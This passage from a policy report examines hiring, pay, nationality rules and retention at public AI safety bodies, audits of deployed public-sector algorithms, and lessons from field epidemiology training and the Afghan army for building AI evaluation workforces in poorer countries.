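The two units expect about 40 more contract posts in 2027, which would bring them to 111 people. But the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) states that these posts depend on budgets the Commission has yet to agree, and that it reserves the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment". It would be premature for a training programme to count them as vacancies.

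CAISI's staffing is harder to establish. The New York Times reports that CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget. Even if it spent all of that on staff, at $250,000 each including overheads, it could employ only 40 people.

The British institute's past growth and the EU's forecast together come to about 75 new posts a year. Between 1,780 and 2,220 people will leave AI safety fellowships in 2026, or at least 23 for each of those posts. Staff departures also create vacancies, and many fellows don't want to work for a government. Still, these two employers are among the best-funded public bodies in the field, and they could hire only a small share of the people already in training.

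### Pay and the time it takes to hire

Civil services usually pay by grade, and a grade that suits a policy adviser may pay far too little to attract someone an AI company also wants. Britain's AI Security Institute gets around this by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary, on a scale set out in its August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Allowance as a share of the total |
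|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | 39–47% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | 44–50% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | 41–46% |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | 40–45% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | 49% |

Without the allowance, a Level 3 employee would earn less than £40,000. The base salary stops rising at Level 6, so any pay rise on promotion to Level 7 has to come from a larger allowance. A regulator in another country that has to follow its ordinary pay scale could offer only something like the base salaries in the third column.

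The pay gap with AI companies is large but hard to measure. The Stack, a technology news site, found that adverts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't state the pay, and recalled a 2018 report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Per year, that is over 300 times the British institute's top salary, but an offer to one star researcher is almost no guide to what a laboratory would pay someone fresh from a fellowship.

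Some people take the lower salary anyway. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the British institute's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. He is an exception to the general pattern of hiring senior people, though a Harvard computer scientist is not a typical junior candidate.

None of the three bodies seems to publish how long it takes to hire someone. The British advert describes six stages, from a written application to an interview with senior leaders, and candidates also need security vetting. In Brussels, the AI Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser in May 2025 despite dozens of applications (Euronews, 2025). The rules for general-purpose AI models were due to take effect that August. This case shows that a public body can have money, applicants and a deadline and still leave an important post empty, although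 one slow senior appointment doesn't prove that the whole office hires slowly.

*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives two likely reasons for the difference in hiring between London and Brussels. The British institute's founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and it started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

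### Passports and years of residence

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff have to meet civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or the right to settle in Britain. A Kenyan or South African policy graduate therefore qualifies as a Commonwealth citizen, but would still need permission to work in Britain. A Filipino or Colombian graduate qualifies only if they have settled in Britain or meet one of the other criteria.

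Vetting excludes more people. Under the institute's general guidance, a counter-terrorism check or ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level requires at least ten. The August advert is stricter, normally requiring five years for the ordinary clearance. Someone who came to London only for Pivotal's nine-week fellowship would fall far short of even the two years. Some of the institute's jobs need no vetting, so foreign fellows should check each advert before ruling themselves out.

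The EU normally requires its contract staff to be citizens of a member state, and US federal agencies mostly hire US citizens. Neither is a realistic employer for most people trained in the programmes described so far, and the UK government is one only for certain jobs. A training programme can easily check an applicant's citizenship, and should probably do so before spending six months preparing her for a career in public AI evaluation.

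The residence rules also complicate a promising offer. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will open the British institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. An evaluator from Kenya could learn a great deal from a year's secondment there, but without clearance she might not be allowed to see the most sensitive work, which is also the hardest to learn elsewhere.

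### Where people go when they leave

There are no published departure rates for these bodies, only individual cases. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving for family reasons and will start a nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area. He calls his job at the institute his favourite so far. Peter Wallich, once a senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, now runs research programmes and mentors researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Transformer reported that at least two people left the EU AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

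All four stayed in the field, so they count as retained unless retention is measured by employer. Irving and Wallich were also senior enough to supervise others. If each supervised two juniors, the institute would have four fewer training places until it hired replacements, although Wallich is now adding to the supply of mentors elsewhere.

The institute has also changed directors. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the science department, and Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis. When someone moves within government, as Ilott did, the government still benefits from their experience.

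### Kenya, Singapore and Malaysia

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that only two of the 11 members of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya and Singapore, are in the Global South. It also says that the new institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. This average can't be right for the whole network, because it implies a total of $110 million. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million, which would leave $22 million for the other ten members, and CAISI's budget is nearly half of that. The $10 million may be a typical figure that excludes Britain.

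Kenya belongs to this network but apparently has no institute of its own. Orembo describes Kenya's membership and a regulatory sandbox (a scheme for trying out new products under supervision) at the Communications Authority as encouraging first steps that still need technical capacity, but she mentions no staff or budget for either. People presumably attend the network's meetings and run the sandbox, but nothing suggests that Kenya is hiring anyone to evaluate models. In their 2025 white paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun and colleagues found no dedicated institute or office in any African state, and only 26.8% of the states they measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

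The white paper mentions that Africa has computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks. Adding two AI specialists to such a team would cost much less than setting up a new institute. The specialists would have a manager with a budget and colleagues who already know how to investigate a failure. This may be the quickest way for an African government to create its first few operational roles, though the team would have to keep the specialists from being drawn into ordinary cyber work.

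Singapore's institute can afford to pay for training. Zach Liu, a Cambridge engineering student from Singapore who took part in ERA's summer 2026 fellowship, is "fully funded" by it, according to ERA. Usually a charity trains someone and then hopes that an employer will want them. An employer that pays for the training chooses the trainee, and can plan a job and a supervisor for their return. But ERA doesn't say whether Liu works for the institute or has promised to, or whether the money covers his degree as well as the fellowship. This is only one case, and it would be worth finding out in 2028 where he works.

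Malaysia led the creation of the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which regional leaders announced at a summit in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's digital ministry did feasibility studies and consulted the other member states. Gonzalez's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* describes a mechanism to support two existing groups of officials, encourage research and connect policymakers with industry. The article does not specify the network's staff or budget. A network like this could help a Cambodian regulator find a Malaysian expert, but it needs coordinators more than evaluators, so it may never employ many graduates of technical programmes.

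### One institute for Africa

Several authors think African countries should pool their resources. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposes two steps for the Africa AI Council, a new body that about 40 countries support through the Smart Africa alliance. The council would first gather existing experts in a temporary working group, which could also represent the continent abroad. It would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI systems deployed in Africa meet safety standards. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute and tests in more than 25 African languages, and Orembo suggests a regional institute under the African Union.

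The financial case for a regional institute is strong. At $10 million a year each, national institutes in all 54 African countries would cost $540 million, whereas one regional institute would cost each country an average of about $185,000. In 2025 African governments announced a $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure, talent and companies, and a regional institute's annual budget would be one six-thousandth of that. Governments may not have the money yet, but the announcement suggests that they could afford an institute and have not made it a priority.

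Pooling would also help with supervision. If Africa had 40 evaluators, ten of them experienced, a single institute could give every junior a supervisor. If each evaluator worked in a different country, the 30 juniors would have no experienced colleague on site.

But a regional institute could not enter a Ghanaian hospital or demand a Kenyan lender's records unless national law allowed it to. It would also put most of the posts in one city. A graduate from Lilongwe might still have to emigrate, though to Kigali or Addis Ababa rather than London, and Malawi's regulator would still have no AI safety staff. Wiaterek and colleagues partly address this, since they expect the task force to support national units and eventually become a forum where those units share what they know.

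They suggest building on existing groups, including ILINA in Nairobi. Abungu coordinates ILINA, so he has a stake in the idea, but ILINA is also one of very few places with people ready to start. A more serious problem is that the council might not want to host a body whose job is to find faults in the products it promotes. When they wrote, the council had published no agenda, and they expected it to concentrate on developing an African AI industry and avoid heavy regulation.

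Wiaterek and colleagues also write of Africa's "exclusion" from the international network, although Kenya is a member. They may mean that one country can't represent all 54, or that Kenya's membership has made little difference so far. Either reading supports their case for a body with its own staff.

### How to recognise an imitation

A government under pressure to do something about AI could pass a strategy, appoint a director and join a network without hiring anyone who can test a model. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms in poorer countries fail, call this "isomorphic mimicry", by analogy with harmless snakes that avoid predators because they have the colours of venomous ones. An organisation that copies the outward form of a successful one can gain the same approval, and sometimes the same funding, without being able to do the work. It then has less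 reason to learn how.

The idea is useful, but it is also easy to use as an insult against any young institution in a poor country. Anyone who applies it to an institute should first check which systems its staff tested in the past year, whether they had the access they needed, and whether anyone changed a product or a decision because of the results.

The British institute has tested more than 30 models, and the New York Times describes its red team sharing faults with companies, which then try to fix them. But companies give it access voluntarily. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If companies did that routinely, the institute could gradually lose its function while keeping its staff, budget and reputation. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can legally demand information, evaluate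 models and impose sanctions, but it only began to enforce its newest rules in 2026 and has had little time to use these powers.

Kenya hasn't claimed to have an institute, so its arrangements can't yet be called mimicry of one. The ASEAN network promises coordination, and its members should judge it by whether officials in one country ever use another's test results. Whether an institute can do more this year than last is a better test than its size. The British taskforce, with 14 researchers in 2023, might have looked like a gesture, but three years later it plainly wasn't.

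Orembo makes a related point about rules. Requiring a transparency report works where courts, journalists and regulators can act on what it reveals, but the same rule may achieve nothing when copied into a country without them.

Mimicry would also make placement counts misleading. A tracer study that relied on LinkedIn would count a graduate as a success if her job title was "AI safety officer", even if her institute had no access to models and she spent her days organising conferences.

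### Who checks the systems already in use?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's more basic objection to the new institutes is that even good ones focus on the wrong problems for most poor countries. The institutes test the most advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. None has a mandate to examine the systems already used to decide who gets welfare, credit or a hospital bed. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in a decade.

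In one of their own audits, they examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children every month and flag the 5% at highest risk to local childhood offices. The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, which would mean that a randomly chosen child who was later separated from her family had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen child who was not.

In a city of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. The model would flag 5,000 children, including 219 (73%) of those 300, and miss the other 81. More than 95% of the children it flagged would not be separated. A caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure might well ignore a child without a flag. The auditors also found that the model scored children aged 16 and 17 although its developers had not trained it on any children of those ages, and that migrant children were probably missing from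 the data because many had no national identification number.

This is a safety function that needs someone who knows how the country's child protection agency works. The institutions that commissioned the report received it in March 2020 and never published it. The auditors don't know whether anyone followed their advice.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's argument should be read with some caution because their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and would benefit if funders required more of them. Their description of the institutes is also a little too sweeping, since the AI Security Institute tests models after release as well as before. But their main point holds. When the British institute took its present name, the government said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias, and a child-welfare model is well outside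 its remit.

The British government says this is deliberate. When asked whether the institute would get legal powers, a minister said existing regulators are best placed to deal with most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). There is a good case for this division. Testing a frontier model takes rare skills, a lot of computing power and secrets that a company will share with only a few agencies. A failure could hurt people in every country, including countries that could never have tested the model. An institute that also had to audit hospital software would do both jobs worse.

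Leaving deployed systems to existing regulators works much better in Britain than in Zambia, however. Britain has regulators for health, finance and data protection that can examine a system at the point of use, though even there the arrangement has gaps. The MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's tests before release hadn't stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. If a country with weak regulators relies on them to check deployed systems, nobody examines those systems at the point of use.

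Frontier risks may not be the right first priority for a country whose frontier models are built abroad. Its government can do little about a model built in California, but it can already inspect its own welfare algorithm, because it owns the data and signed the contract. It could reasonably rely on Britain's tests of frontier models and spend its own money on checking the algorithms it uses. Few governments do this now. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than half of one per cent, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight.

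The dispute matters to trainers because people who learn to test frontier models have only a few dozen possible posts, mostly in rich countries, while those who learn to audit deployed systems have an enormous amount of work to do and almost nobody to pay for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits lack funded demand, and that people would develop the skills if someone required audits and paid for them. They want development banks and foundations to make an independent evaluation a condition of funding, which they say no major funder does now.

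Germany's development agency has come closest to creating such posts. It paid Eticas for 13 short assessments of projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a model that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. The project teams cooperated and got useful advice, but those who followed it received no certificate and gained no advantage with buyers or funders. About three assessments a year would keep perhaps one or two people employed.

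A general audit requirement would create far more posts. If each of Latin America's 234 known public algorithms were audited every three years, and each audit took two people four months, the region would need about 52 full-time auditors. That is ten times the number of Brazilians impactRIO's director could list as working full-time on AI safety.

### Posts that the law creates

The EU's 40 posts exist, if only on paper, because the AI Act gave the Commission duties that require staff. Laws can also create jobs outside government by making companies pay for scrutiny, as Illinois will by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits are valuable for training because, unlike a bounty or a one-off grant, they provide the same work every year, so an audit firm can hire a junior in 2028 and expect to need her in 2029.

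How many jobs an audit law creates depends mainly on whom it covers. If a law applied to ten large developers and each annual audit took four people three months, it would support ten full-time posts. If it applied to every hospital, bank and public agency that used AI for important decisions, it could support thousands, though many of the audits might be superficial. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors have a reason to prefer lenient ones, so the law needs some check on quality for these posts to involve real safety work.

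California's register of AI auditors could help graduates of little-known programmes if it tested competence, as licensing does for nurses. They could then cite their registration instead of a reference from a famous mentor. If the register only listed names, clients would depend on reputation as much as before. A register also can't create demand for audits unless a rule like Illinois's obliges someone to buy them.

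Britain's market for AI assurance has grown without a general audit law. The government counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. Only 84 of the firms specialised in it. In a separate survey of people who considered themselves part of the auditing field, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit. Many of the 12,500 employees probably do consulting or compliance work that is related to safety but not central to it.

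Private auditors have a clear advantage over public institutes as employers because they don't have to apply civil service nationality rules. A firm in Chicago could pay a team in Cape Town to run tests remotely, much as the British institute bought evaluations from AI Safety South Africa. Whether firms do so will depend partly on the audit laws' rules on where the auditor must be and who may see the company's data. Trainers outside the United States have until 2028 to find out and to ask the firms which skills they would pay for.

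## Older programmes with longer records: field epidemiologists and the Afghan army

Most AI safety training is too recent to show how its graduates' careers will turn out, but two older efforts have much longer records. Since 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has helped other countries train field epidemiologists, who detect disease outbreaks and work out their causes. The United States also spent two decades building Afghanistan's army and police, which collapsed in August 2021. In both cases outsiders trained local people for protective work that a local government would eventually have to run, and researchers or auditors later checked what had become of the trainees.

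### Apprentices in the health ministry

A Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP) resembles an apprenticeship. Most trainees already work in public health, and they learn by doing their ministry's investigations under a supervisor. *One Field Epidemiologist per 200,000 Population* (Williams, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) describes three levels. Frontline training lasts three months and is for district surveillance staff. The nine-month Intermediate and two-year Advanced programmes prepare people for regional and national work.

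The first two African programmes began in Zimbabwe in 1993 and Uganda in 1994. *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa* (Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues, 2010) reports that health ministries, universities and local governments jointly ran them with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Trainees spent 25–30% of the two years in classes and the rest in a ministry department or a provincial or district health office. A ministry therefore gets useful work from its trainees before they graduate, and senior officials can see how good they are. Short courses offer less of this. In Guinea-Bissau, 83 of 198 graduates of the short Frontline course (42%) had taken part in an outbreak investigation or emergency response, according to *Strengthening surveillance, disease detection, and outbreak response through Guinea-Bissau’s Frontline Field Epidemiology Training Program*.

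Papua New Guinea has a lighter version of the nine-month programme. Staff keep their ordinary jobs, attend workshops and spend up to a tenth of their time on field projects. Some early trainees had never used a computer, according to *Building public health capacity*, an evaluation of the programme (Flint, White and colleagues, 2026).

CDC often sends a resident advisor, a senior epidemiologist who works in the country and helps train 5 to 15 people a year. Local graduates are supposed to take over from the advisor, and in Papua New Guinea some have. Sixteen of the 49 graduates who answered Flint's survey had become trainers or mentors. A programme that trains its own supervisors can eventually overcome the supervisor shortage that limits AI safety fellowships, though it needs an experienced outsider for the first few years.

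CDC's web page *Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP)* puts the number of people trained since 1980 at more than 25,000. Flint and colleagues give a worldwide figure of over 40,000, which presumably covers more programmes. Neither figure shows how many of these people still investigate outbreaks.

### Where the graduates went

Few people seem to drop out of field epidemiology programmes. Subramanian, Herrera and Kelly (2013), in *An evaluation of the global network of field epidemiology and laboratory training programmes*, counted 3,678 graduates by August 2012, about 73% of everyone who had enrolled, which implies roughly 5,040 enrolments. Another 1,269 people were still in training, so if the total includes them, fewer than 100 had left early.

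Mukanga and colleagues followed 261 graduates of the Ugandan and Zimbabwean programmes. Of these, 223 (85%) were working in their home country, 25 were abroad and 11 had died. The records had no information on the other two (under 1%). Programme staff update these records at least once a year by email or telephone, so the study has no survey response rate.

Many of those who stayed in the country worked outside its government. Health ministries employed 105 of the 261, and local governments and other ministries employed another 21, so 48% had government jobs. (The paper's abstract gives 46.2% for health ministries alone, but 105 out of 261 is 40%.) Most of the others worked for charities, universities and international agencies, where many presumably still used their training.

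Retention also differed greatly between the countries included in the 85% figure. In Uganda, 86% of the first five cohorts had stayed, nearly the same share as in the later ones. In Zimbabwe, all 39 people in the last four cohorts had stayed, but only 24 of the 44 from earlier cohorts had. The Zimbabwean programme may have improved, or its recent graduates may not yet have had time to leave a country whose economy was getting worse. Following up with the same 39 people ten years later would show which explanation is right.

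Mukanga and colleagues contrast the programmes' graduates with African medical graduates in general, at least 40% of whom emigrate in the data they cite. This comparison makes the programmes look somewhat better at retaining people than they are, because applicants needed at least two years of field experience and many already had careers and families at home when they enrolled. Still, a trainer that wants people to stay can copy this admission rule. WhiteBox and Condor did the opposite and chose students at the most mobile stage of their lives.

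Other programmes have measured employment rather than residence. *Public health systems strengthening in Africa* covers the first 30 graduates of South Africa's programme. *Creating “boots on the ground”* (Magpantay, Cacho and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the Philippines since 1987. In Papua New Guinea, 49 of 75 graduates (65%) answered a survey.

| Programme | Graduates | What was counted | Result |
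|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda and Zimbabwe | 261 | Working in the home country | 223 (85%) |
| Uganda and Zimbabwe | 261 | Working for government | 126 (48%) |
| South Africa, to 2011 | 30 | Working in the public health sector | 24 (80%) |
| Papua New Guinea, 2013–2019 | 75, of whom 49 replied | Working for government | 38 of 47 who named an employer (81%) |
| Philippines, over 35 years | 128 | Working in government epidemiology | 49 (38%) |

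The Philippine result looks by far the worst, but it uses the strictest definition and covers the longest period. Some of the 128 have retired or died, and others have moved to different posts. Of the five results, the Philippine one is also the closest to a count of people in operational roles, so a funder who wants to know how many investigators a country has would learn more from the 38% than from the 85%.

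For Papua New Guinea, the true share working in government could be between 51% and 88%, depending on the 28 people who did not reply or name an employer. The upper half of that range is more likely, because Flint and colleagues had records of the non-respondents' jobs and found no significant difference in type of employer between them and the respondents. With only 75 people, however, they would have missed a modest difference.

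Elsewhere the evidence is less precise. Jones, Dicker and colleagues (2017), in *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs*, estimate that about 80% of recent graduates still work for a health ministry or its equivalent. *Preparedness of the Ghana Health Service for field epidemiology and applied biostatistics*, a review from 2026, cites 68% retention in Ghana and adds that rates below 50% are common in Africa. These claims can both be true only if they define retention differently or cover different periods. Some programmes cannot supply the data at all. When researchers asked six of them about their laboratory trainees, only Kenya and Tanzania gave details of where people had worked before and after, according to *Field Epidemiology and Laboratory Training Program, Where Is the L-Track?*

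### Using the training at work

Most trainees already worked in public health before the course, and none of these studies has a comparison group, so retention shows little about what the training achieved. What graduates do at work is more informative.

In Papua New Guinea, 47 of the 49 respondents (96%) held jobs that required field epidemiology. Even if none of the 26 non-respondents did, the share would be 63%. Graduates reported investigating 588 outbreaks, about half as leaders and half in support. The number of separate outbreaks is probably lower, because two graduates who worked on the same one would each have reported it. One graduate traced an outbreak of diarrhoea to a hospital's contaminated water tanks, which were then emptied and cleaned.

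Thirty-two of the 49 had been promoted since the course. Of the 31 who rated the course's contribution to their promotion, 30 called it moderately or very important. Some would have been promoted anyway, since most were mid-career professionals. The ratings may also be too high, because people like to credit promotions to their skills.

*Field Epidemiology Training Program global evaluation* (Moore, Rémy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,493 graduates from 49 countries in 2022, and 71% found the skills very or extremely relevant to their work. The survey recruited people partly through other participants, which tends to reach graduates still in touch with their profession. The Papua New Guinea survey is smaller but easier to interpret, because the evaluators had a list of every graduate.

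Even there, graduates in the right jobs did not always get enough practice. Graduates investigated an average of one outbreak a year, and six of the 49 had investigated none since the course. Some told interviewers that they spent most of their time treating patients, or that senior managers did not know what they could do. One had forgotten how to use pivot tables and kept having to ask colleagues. Five of the 20 graduates interviewed described jealousy from co-workers.

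These people had salaries, colleagues and a ministry with legal responsibility for outbreaks, and some of them still lost their skills.

### One epidemiologist for every 200,000 people

Field epidemiology has an agreed staffing target, which AI safety lacks. The World Health Organization's evaluation tool calls for one trained field epidemiologist, or equivalent, per 200,000 people.

The number was chosen rather casually. American states had reported that they needed between 1.1 and 1.4 epidemiologists per 100,000 people, and one per 100,000 became an acceptable standard for state health departments. Between 2010 and 2012, CDC specialists halved that standard to one per 200,000 to suit poorer countries. They had no comparable surveys from abroad, so they counted graduates of the Intermediate and Advanced programmes in place of working epidemiologists.

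Jones and colleagues wrote that few countries had met the target by 2014. In 2020 Williams and colleagues reported that 3 of the 17 countries receiving CDC support for these programmes had met it. Large countries had trained about as many people as small ones, although they needed far more. Some responded by tripling or quadrupling their class sizes.

Counting graduates makes the target easier to meet than it should be. An earlier version of the target, in Ijaz, Kasowski and colleagues' *International Health Regulations—What Gets Measured Gets Done* (2012), required the epidemiologists to be active in the public health sector. Papua New Guinea, with just over 10 million people, needs slightly more than 50. Its 75 graduates would be enough, but the survey confirmed only 38 in government. The Philippines had 128 graduates and 49 epidemiologists in government, both far below the 500 or more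 it would need.

National totals also do not show where people work. Charaa, Letaief and colleagues (2026), in *Field epidemiology training in Tunisia*, found that the country had 50 Intermediate graduates, or 0.83 per 200,000 people, against a target of one. But 16 of the 50 worked in national offices, and only 6 of Tunisia's 24 governorates met the target. Another six had no Intermediate graduate, including Sousse, which has more than 762,000 people. The national total is only about ten short of the target, but meeting it in every governorate would take 43 more graduates. The shortfall may be larger still, because the roster does not record who has since retired or changed jobs.

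The target still gave countries a reason to expand their programmes, and it let researchers in Tunisia show where the gaps were. It is most useful when it prompts people to check who is actually doing the job.

### No grade, low pay and foreign money

Most health ministries have no job classification for epidemiologists, according to Williams and colleagues. Tunisia's civil service does not formally recognise the role either. A graduate may therefore return to a post whose job description omits outbreaks, under a manager who doesn't have to release her when one occurs. She also has no obvious next step in her career.

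Mukanga and colleagues think that agreeing career paths in advance was one of the main reasons their graduates stayed. Ministries, universities and other partners met while setting up each programme and decided which positions graduates would hold. Agreeing positions in advance costs little, and the explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. In Papua New Guinea, most of the graduates who replied also stayed in government, although they were still asking for a clear career path. Retention may depend more on choosing people who already have secure jobs, while a career path determines whether they get to use what they learned.

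Papua New Guinea has begun to create such posts. One graduate persuaded the authorities to establish the country's first provincial position for a field epidemiologist. The programme started in 2013 and took years to produce this result, which a count of people trained would hardly reflect.

Pay is another problem. *Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program*, a 2021 evaluation, recommends better salaries and working conditions, and says the programme should find ways to support itself. *Main challenges of the detection in the context of global health security*, a review of official evaluations, found high staff turnover in 16 of the 94 countries it covered, and a shortage of specialists in surveillance, epidemiology, laboratory work or veterinary services in 59.

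Programmes also depend heavily on donors. Tunisia ran no Intermediate course between 2019 and 2022 and has started none since. Charaa and colleagues suspect that short funding cycles caused at least part of the first interruption. Meanwhile, half of the 28 graduates whose ages are known are within seven years of retirement.

The Philippines shows how a small programme can run for decades without building up a workforce. Its programme produced 128 graduates in 35 years, or about 18 every five years. Of the 49 still working in government epidemiology, 17 expect to retire within five years. Even if every new graduate took a government epidemiology job, the total would rise only to 50 over that period. The Philippines has since turned to shorter Intermediate courses to train more people.

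### An army that existed partly on paper

The Afghan effort was much larger. The United States appropriated nearly $90 billion for Afghanistan's security forces, which collapsed quickly without American troops, according to the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR, 2026). SIGAR was the official watchdog for the money until it closed in January 2026.

On paper the forces had about 300,000 members, but many of the people they trained did not stay. As late as 2020 the army had to replace nearly a quarter of its soldiers each year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An army of 100 that replaces 25% of its soldiers each year has to train another 100 people every four years to stay the same size. After 12 years its trainers could truthfully report that they had trained 400 soldiers, while 100 were serving. Pressure to grow quickly made matters worse, because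 the training period was halved to meet it.

Some of the soldiers on the Afghan army's payroll did not exist. Task & Purpose describes these "ghost soldiers" as a way to siphon off money and equipment. A commander could invent names, or keep deserters and dead men on the list, and pocket their wages, so the people best placed to correct the numbers were profiting from them. Ghost soldiers also make retention look better than it is, because their names stay on the payroll.

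Many of the real soldiers relied on foreigners for essential work. Contractors often ran supply systems and directed air strikes for the Afghans, and many foreign advisers were themselves "poorly trained and experienced for their mission", according to a SIGAR passage quoted by The Intercept (2023).

The consequences spread from one part of the forces to another. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) explains that the army could not move its stockpiles by road fast enough and relied on a small, overstretched air force to deliver them. The air force needed American contractors to maintain its helicopters. According to VOA, an Afghan general told SIGAR that the contractors left in spring 2021 and that within months 60% of the Black Hawks could no longer fly. Soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition. Michigan Public (2022) reports that Afghanistan realised only four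 months before the withdrawal that its military had "no logistics and supply capability".

An army can therefore have enough trained infantry and still fail because nobody can repair the helicopters. To find this weakness, someone had to ask what would stop working when the foreigners left. A more accurate count of the infantry would not have revealed it.

Better training alone would probably not have saved the Afghan government. In its interim report, SIGAR called the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the single most important factor in the collapse, partly because it destroyed morale. SIGAR's Gene Aloise told reporters that corruption was the biggest problem of the 20 years and had weakened the armed forces (Defense One, 2025). President Ashraf Ghani also kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists. Some of the evidence comes from former officers with a reason to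 blame someone else, but American and Afghan officers agree that the withdrawal of contractors contributed to the collapse.

In March 2014 General Joseph Dunford, who commanded the American forces, warned the Senate that the Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate once foreign troops left, and that only the pace was in doubt. SIGAR, the United States' independent auditor, reported in 2017 that the Afghan forces could not secure the whole country. But an audit helps only if the people paying for the programme are prepared to change it.

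### What AI safety trainers could copy

Training people in their existing posts is the easiest feature to copy. A data protection authority or a cyber incident response team could release two employees for a tenth of their time over nine months, as health offices in Papua New Guinea do. The employees might investigate a complaint that a hospital's chatbot had recommended the wrong dose of a drug. Their employer would not need to create a post first, and it would still have the finished investigation if both employees later left.

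It would also need someone to supervise them. A funder could pay an experienced evaluator to work inside the authority for two or three years, as a CDC resident advisor does. Williams and colleagues consider 5 to 15 trainees a year too slow for a large country's health system, but few countries have close to that many posts in AI safety.

The second feature to copy is a named employer that has agreed in advance what graduates will do. Before a ministry sends anyone on a course, the agreement should name the task and the supervisor, set a job grade, and reserve a share of working time for AI safety. Without reserved time, an employee can hold the right post but spend her days on other work, as some of Papua New Guinea's epidemiologists do.

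An independent evaluator should also count the results. A tracer study of a small programme is cheap, and the evaluator could telephone a sample of employers to check what the graduates do. The study should count separately the people trained, the people employed and the people doing the work they were trained for.

The Afghan case also suggests a yearly test in which a local team carries out an evaluation from start to finish without its foreign mentors, donated computing or visiting engineers. If the team cannot do it, the funder will know what to train people for, or pay for, next. A team in Cape Town or Nairobi could reasonably keep buying computing from abroad, as most organisations do, but it should know what would happen if a sponsor stopped paying.

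### What does not carry over

An FETP can teach much the same methods for decades. Its trainees list the cases, look for what the sick people have in common and compare them with people who stayed well. This works for cholera and often for new diseases. Tests of AI systems go out of date much faster, because a benchmark that is hard for one year's models may be trivial for the next year's. The tools taught at the start of a two-year course could be obsolete by the end.

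Incident investigation is probably the best candidate for a similar programme. Preserving records, interviewing users and establishing the order of events should remain useful skills when AI models change. Frontier evaluation is a weaker candidate because its graduates would need regular retraining.

The larger difference is that health ministries already investigate outbreaks. They have laboratories, legal powers and a budget, however inadequate, and they must respond when people fall ill, with or without foreign trainers. An FETP makes them better at work they already consider their job. Most governments have no office that routinely investigates AI failures, so a trainee might have no cases to work on and no superior who had ever handled one.

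An AI programme could start with failures that an existing authority must already deal with, such as a breach of personal data or a faulty medical device. But if an office handled only one such case every two years, its staff would get even less practice than the epidemiologists in Papua New Guinea. They would need to practise on old cases or join investigations in neighbouring countries.

A staffing target per head of population would not suit AI evaluation either. Larger populations usually have more outbreaks, and each has to be investigated where it happens, but one good test of a frontier model can serve every country that uses the model. At one per 200,000 people, Brazil would need more than 1,000 AI evaluators, regardless of how many AI systems its hospitals, banks and welfare offices use. A target based on the number of systems to audit, such as 52 auditors for Latin America's 234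 known public algorithms, would make more sense.
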